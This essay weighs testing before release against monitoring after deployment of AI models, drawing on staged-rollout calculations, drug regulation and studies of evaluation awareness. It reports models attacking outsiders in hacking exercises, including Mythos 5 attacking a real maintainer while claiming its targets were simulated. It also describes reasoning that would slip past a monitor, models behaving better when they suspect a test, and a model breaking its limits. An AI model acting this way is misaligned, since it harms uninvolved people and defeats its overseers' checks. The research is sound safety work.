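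Employees need different protection, because they may know about an incident that their employer has decided not to report. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who wanted to warn Services Australia in August about an agent reading health statistics would probably not have been protected.

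Confidentiality is harder to settle because secrecy is sometimes justified. Publishing details of the Medicare flaw before 15 September would have helped attackers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries instead. Summaries can show which kinds of failure are common, but an engineer at another company would need to know the task, the tools and the sequence of actions to build a test. Once the affected organisation has fixed the flaw, there is much less reason to withhold those details.

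## Can observation in use replace testing before release?

Incident reports and much of what developers learn from monitoring come after something has gone wrong. Whether a developer can rely on monitoring and test less before release depends mainly on how much harm the failures cause and how closely early use resembles later use.

### Three positions

OpenAI favours iterative deployment, which means giving a model to a few users, watching closely, correcting what goes wrong and then widening access. After its long-running model broke its limits in ways the company's tests had missed, OpenAI wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". On this view, engineers build the next tests from the failures they see during limited use.

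The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models behave in tests and in the real world. In one study it cites, models trained to sound warm became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. The report concludes that some harms appear only in use. That seems too strong, because although standard benchmarks missed these errors, a developer could have found them before release by asking both versions the right questions.

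The case for testing before release is that some harms can't be undone. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, note that modern safety engineers prefer designing hazards out to responding to accidents. Automated systems can also fail faster than people can respond, and a model is harder to withdraw once customers depend on it. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models before releasing them, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Evidence from users would have come only after somebody had tried to develop one.

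A third group wants developers to use monitoring to find out which tests are wrong, and testing to look for the failures that users must never be the first to discover. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work for medical AI. Developers would test the underlying model, then the product, then run shadow trials or staged rollouts. They would use what they learn from monitoring to change the requirements, training and tests for the next version. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, want each team to set numerical pass marks that fit the clinical risk of its product.

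O'Brien and colleagues also belong in this group, since they plan for what to do when testing has failed. They list five kinds of correction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. A developer that can only shut the model down may hesitate for days, but it has less reason to wait if it can halve the number of requests per hour instead.

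None of these positions abandons testing, and OpenAI itself calls evaluation before release essential. They differ on how much a developer must know before release and which failures it may leave for users to discover. Bengio and colleagues, whose report deliberately recommends no policy, describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait.

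### How much harm a stage prevents

As an illustration, suppose a service handles 100 million interactions a day, and a new version fails in 1 of every 100,000. Monitoring detects half the failures, the alarm goes off at the fifth detection, and rolling back takes two days.

| | 1% stage | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions a day | 1 million | 100 million |
| Failures a day | 10 | 1,000 |
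| Time until the alarm | about a day | about 15 minutes |
| Failures before the alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Failures during the rollback | 20 | 2,000 |
| Total | 30 | about 2,000 |

In general, the expected number of failures is

k/d + N × s × p × T,

where k is the number of detections that sets off the alarm and d is the share of failures detected. N is the number of interactions a day at full release, s is the share of traffic in the stage, p is the failure rate and T is the number of days the rollback takes.

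Staging the release reduces only the failures that happen after the alarm. Ten people suffer a failure before the alarm in either case, and a smaller stage spreads those ten over more days. Raising the alarm at the first detection would cut the ten to two but cause many more false alarms, and even a perfect detector can't detect anything until one failure has occurred.

A faster rollback also reduces the second term. If the developer could roll back in an hour, a full release would cause about 52 failures instead of 2,000, which is close to the result of the 1% stage. But this assumes that monitors detect failures immediately. Someone who gets bad tax advice may not find out until the tax office writes to them. If every detection came 30 days late, the 1% stage would cause another 300 failures and the full release another 30,000. Staging therefore helps most when harm is slow to appear, provided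 the stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear.

Now suppose the version fails only once in a billion interactions. The 1% stage would average one failure in about 1,000 days. If it lasted a month, there would be a 97% chance of no failures, and the developer would move on. After full release, the version would fail about every ten days, and the fifth detection would come after about 100 days and ten failures. Ten wrongly formatted invoices wouldn't matter much, but even one failure would be a disaster if it meant an agent wiping a hospital's patient records.

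Random testing would do no better, since it would take about three billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The advantage of testing is that the tester can choose the conditions. Suppose the agent deletes records only when it has an administrator's password and the disk is full. If that combination arises in 1 of every 10 million interactions, and the agent deletes records in 1% of those cases, the overall rate is one failure in a billion. A tester who sets up these conditions with invented patient records needs only about 300 runs for the same 95% chance.

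Testers have to think of a situation before they can test it, and advocates of iterative deployment doubt that anyone can think of them all. Observing real use can help testers find situations they missed before a failure occurs. For example, usage records might show that hospitals are giving agents administrator passwords more often, which nobody writing the tests had expected. Engineers could then test agents in that situation without waiting for one to delete anything. The best argument for combining observation with testing is that testers can use common, harmless events to work out where to look for rare, harmful ones.

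### A stage is also a test

A limited rollout stage takes place in the real world, but the developer still chooses who takes part, what the system can reach and how closely anyone watches. The stage screens out systems that misbehave under those conditions, but not those that misbehave only with wider access or less scrutiny.

A system can pass an early stage of a rollout and cause harm later without planning to. For example, a coding agent might delete databases only when it has a particular password, and it would pass the early stage because careful customers would never give it that password.

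Suppose a developer could make 1,000 candidate systems, 100 of which would misbehave once everyone was using them. The stage catches 90% of the systems that misbehave under its conditions and never rejects a good one. The number of bad systems it catches depends on how many of them misbehave during the stage.

| | Most show themselves early | Few do |
|---|---|---|
| Would misbehave at scale | 100 | 100 |
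| Would also misbehave in the stage | 80 | 10 |
| Caught by the stage | 72 | 9 |
| Bad systems that pass | 28 | 91 |
| Good systems that pass | 900 | 900 |
| Share of passing systems that are bad | 3.0% | 9.2% |

This is Bayes' rule in whole numbers. If c is the share of bad systems that the stage catches, the chance that a system with a clean record is bad falls from 10% to

0.1(1 − c) / [0.1(1 − c) + 0.9].

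A clean stage is reassuring when c = 72%, but the developer learns almost nothing from it when c = 9%, even though the record looks the same in both cases. Repeating the stage under the same conditions hardly helps, because most of the bad systems that passed once will pass again. In these examples, a second clean stage lowers the risk only to 2.3% and 9.1%, respectively.

The share of bad systems that get through also depends on what the developer does with the ones that fail. Suppose that most bad systems fail early, and that the developer retrains the 72 it caught until they pass, instead of discarding them. If half have improved and half have learned to behave only under the stage's conditions, 64 of the 1,000 systems that have now passed are bad. That is 6.4%, more than twice the 3% that discarding them would have left. OpenAI retrained its long-running model after the failures it had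 seen, so the several quiet weeks that followed may only show that the model had learned to behave under those conditions.

A developer can't tell from a clean record which column of the table applies. The reasons a model gives for holding back may help the developer tell. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models hacking exercises in 100 simulated scenarios, each with an authorised target. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They switched off the classifiers that usually block hacking requests and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to parties outside the exercise.

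| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack on outsiders | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
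| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it had met practical obstacles or expected to. Its score might rise with better tools or fewer restrictions, which users get as a developer widens access. The rise in attacks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra might partly reflect a growing ability to get past such obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues call the reasons indicative only, because models often gave several and their written reasoning may not show what determined their decision.

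### Do models act differently when a situation seems real?

The selection problem would be worst if a model behaved well because it believed it was being tested. Researchers have looked for this by changing what a model is told, or what it seems to believe, while keeping the task the same.

Telling a model that it is in a test can improve its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. In one task, the researchers began every prompt with a note saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. This shows that wording can change the result, but a note like this may also work as a request to be careful, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the models were hiding anything.

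Steering avoids this problem because it doesn't change the prompt. Researchers find internal signals associated with a concept and strengthen or weaken them while the model runs. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers weakened signals associated with "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned being tested much less and misbehaved more. This is some of the most direct evidence that recognising a test can reduce misbehaviour. But the model might also have misbehaved more because weakening those signals made it worse at noticing dangerous requests.

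A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example in which steering a model towards test awareness made it comply with a request it had otherwise refused. In another example, steering it away from test awareness led it to carry out a harmful task. Test awareness may make a model more careful because it expects to be graded, or less careful because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. With only one example of each, the paper shows that both effects can happen but not how often.

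In July 2026, during one of AISI's own hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who had no connection with the test. Its reasoning described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas", so it seemed to think nothing was at stake. If this belief caused the attack, telling the model that its targets were real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from the moment before the attack. An agent on a long job periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person, that the maintainer was unrelated to the evaluation, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with another AI model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

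After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. Only adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack made a large difference, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

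Five other models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between words and behaviour was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they don't have the training information needed to check.

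The finding is a problem for monitors that read a model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real target during one of Anthropic's exercises. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because the model wrote in its reasoning that the targets weren't real. A monitor has to check such claims against independent evidence.

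### The objection that stated belief is not the cause

The Mythos 5 result supports a wider objection to this research, that what a model writes about its situation may have little to do with why it acts. The model may choose an action first and mention a test afterwards, or it may mention a test because its training data contain many discussions of AI tests.

Researchers tested whether a model's remarks about being tested affect its answers by inserting such a remark into the written reasoning of eight models with published weights. The remark made almost no difference when inserted a third of the way through the reasoning, but at the start it moved answers to political questions about 11 percentage points towards not taking a side. This fits the idea that a model settles on an answer early and then explains it. It doesn't rule out that being tested affects answers in ways that don't appear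 in the written reasoning.

Models can apparently carry such information without writing it down. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal signals of six models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones reasonably well in every model. The paper warns that recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are related but separate. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most of the open-weight models almost never mentioned a test in scenarios designed to provoke misconduct. A monitor that searches for such remarks would therefore find little, whether or not the models had recognised the scenarios as tests.

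It is also difficult to convince a model that a situation is real. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told models that they were in deployment and then asked whether the conversation was a test. Between 15% and 55% of the time, the models still said it was a test, and they said so more often if the message was written in the style of an AI researcher. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a related difficulty with a model trained to reveal when it suspects a test. Telling it that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the suspicion, while telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. Developers can test a deployed model, so being deployed does not rule out being in an evaluation.

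Baek and colleagues suggest that models sometimes misbehave because they have worked out what a safety researcher hopes to find. They argue that a model hiding bad intentions should behave well whenever it suspects a test, yet models that suspect a test still misbehave. They admit that a sufficiently clever schemer might also misbehave when it suspects a test, and they couldn't distinguish the two explanations by studying internal signals. If they are right, some tests overstate how badly a model will treat ordinary users, and observation in use would lower the estimate.

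In AISI's newest results, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models attacked rarely or never, but they considered that possibility much more often. These models may be safer, better at recognising the test, or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. The researchers also recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation, since some models say this in real use too.

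More realistic tests will solve only part of this problem. Williams and colleagues found that simulated everyday chats produced rates of test awareness close to those in real use, but the most serious failures would not happen in everyday chats. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many dangerous situations involve tasks that nobody yet gives to a model. A model asked to run a power station could reasonably suspect a test, even in a convincing simulation. The same suspicion might make its first weeks in a real power station look safer than later ones, when such work had become routine. An early stage without problems would then provide less reassurance about the jobs that matter most.

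*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable, give outside testers proper access and strengthen the safeguards around models in use. These recommendations don't depend on settling the cause. Readable reasoning is worth keeping even if it sometimes misleads, because Järviniemi and colleagues found it crucial to understanding the Mythos 5 incident.

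### What use can teach the tests

Comparing tests with use improves the tests only where somebody can tell a failure from a success, and more data doesn't always make that possible. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly classed Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Both sides were studying the same system in use, but they disagreed about which measure of fairness it should meet. A developer who hasn't decided what counts as a failure will run into the same disagreement when reviewing its own logs.

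The comparison also needs enough failures to count. Calculator hacking was common enough for OpenAI to discover that its forecast was 21 times too low. If a test understated a one-in-a-billion failure by the same factor, the 1% stage in the earlier example would need almost three years to show a single case. Tests that did well on common faults are only weak evidence about rare catastrophes, unless the two have similar causes.

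Even when use clearly reveals a fault, the correction may be rushed. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a company fixing a released system usually has no time to retrain the whole model. It may add a filter or change an instruction, as OpenAI did on the first night of the sycophancy episode, and the underlying tendency may remain. Before release, the company could delay the launch and retrain. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe current corrections after release as limited in effect and disruptive to businesses that depend on a model.

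Tests also go out of date as people learn to use a product. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think patients and doctors will phrase questions differently and expect different things from the answers as they gain experience with a medical chatbot. The researchers consider complaints and reports of serious harm insufficient for tracking this change. A team that samples ordinary conversations can update its test questions before anybody is hurt.

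### The comparison with drugs

Drug regulators have combined testing before release with observation in use for decades. A new drug usually goes to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, then often to thousands, and surveillance continues after approval. People in the field don't expect the trials to find everything. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the 3/n rule shows only that the reaction probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000.

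The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows how hard the remaining problems can be to detect in ordinary use. US regulators approved it in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common among older people anyway, so a doctor who saw one in a patient taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug. The decisive evidence that the drug was the cause came from a trial comparing it with a placebo, conducted while millions of people were already taking it.

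AI developers could keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model for months and compare how they fare with users of the new one. The usual A/B test also assigns users at random, but it often lasts days and measures approval. To study a chatbot's effect on loneliness, for example, developers would have to run a longer trial and ask users how lonely they feel.

Medicine has a strong tradition of surveillance, but it doesn't automatically extend to AI. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. This figure is only a rough guide to what happens in hospitals, because some of the other 91% may have had informal monitoring, and a company with a plan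 may not follow it.

Dolin and colleagues add that hospitals often check these tools by hand and at irregular intervals, and that they rely on average accuracy, which can hide a serious decline for one group of patients. The paper covers predictive tools, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of a disease, but not chatbots. Predictive tools should be easier to monitor than chatbots, because a diagnosis eventually turns out to be right or wrong.

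AI systems are harder to test than drugs in several ways. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model's instructions or give it new tools overnight. O'Brien and colleagues point out that outsiders can also find ways to make a released model more capable, so evidence from before release may describe a weaker system than the one people are using. A model, unlike a drug, may also detect that it is being tested. Researchers in drug trials often keep patients from knowing whether they have received the drug or a placebo, but nobody has a reliable way to keep a model from detecting a test.

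A patient in a drug trial has agreed to take part, and an adverse reaction mostly harms that patient, but neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia had agreed to be part of OpenAI's tests. Patients also react to a drug independently, whereas hundreds of agents can copy one another's discoveries. In most countries a drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a new drug, while AI developers generally decide for themselves when a model is ready.

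In other respects, AI developers are better placed than drug regulators, who rely partly on doctors to report side effects, most of which go unreported. A developer can search its own logs, subject to privacy limits, and withdraw a hosted model from every user within hours. But these advantages depend on keeping control of the model, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their plan.
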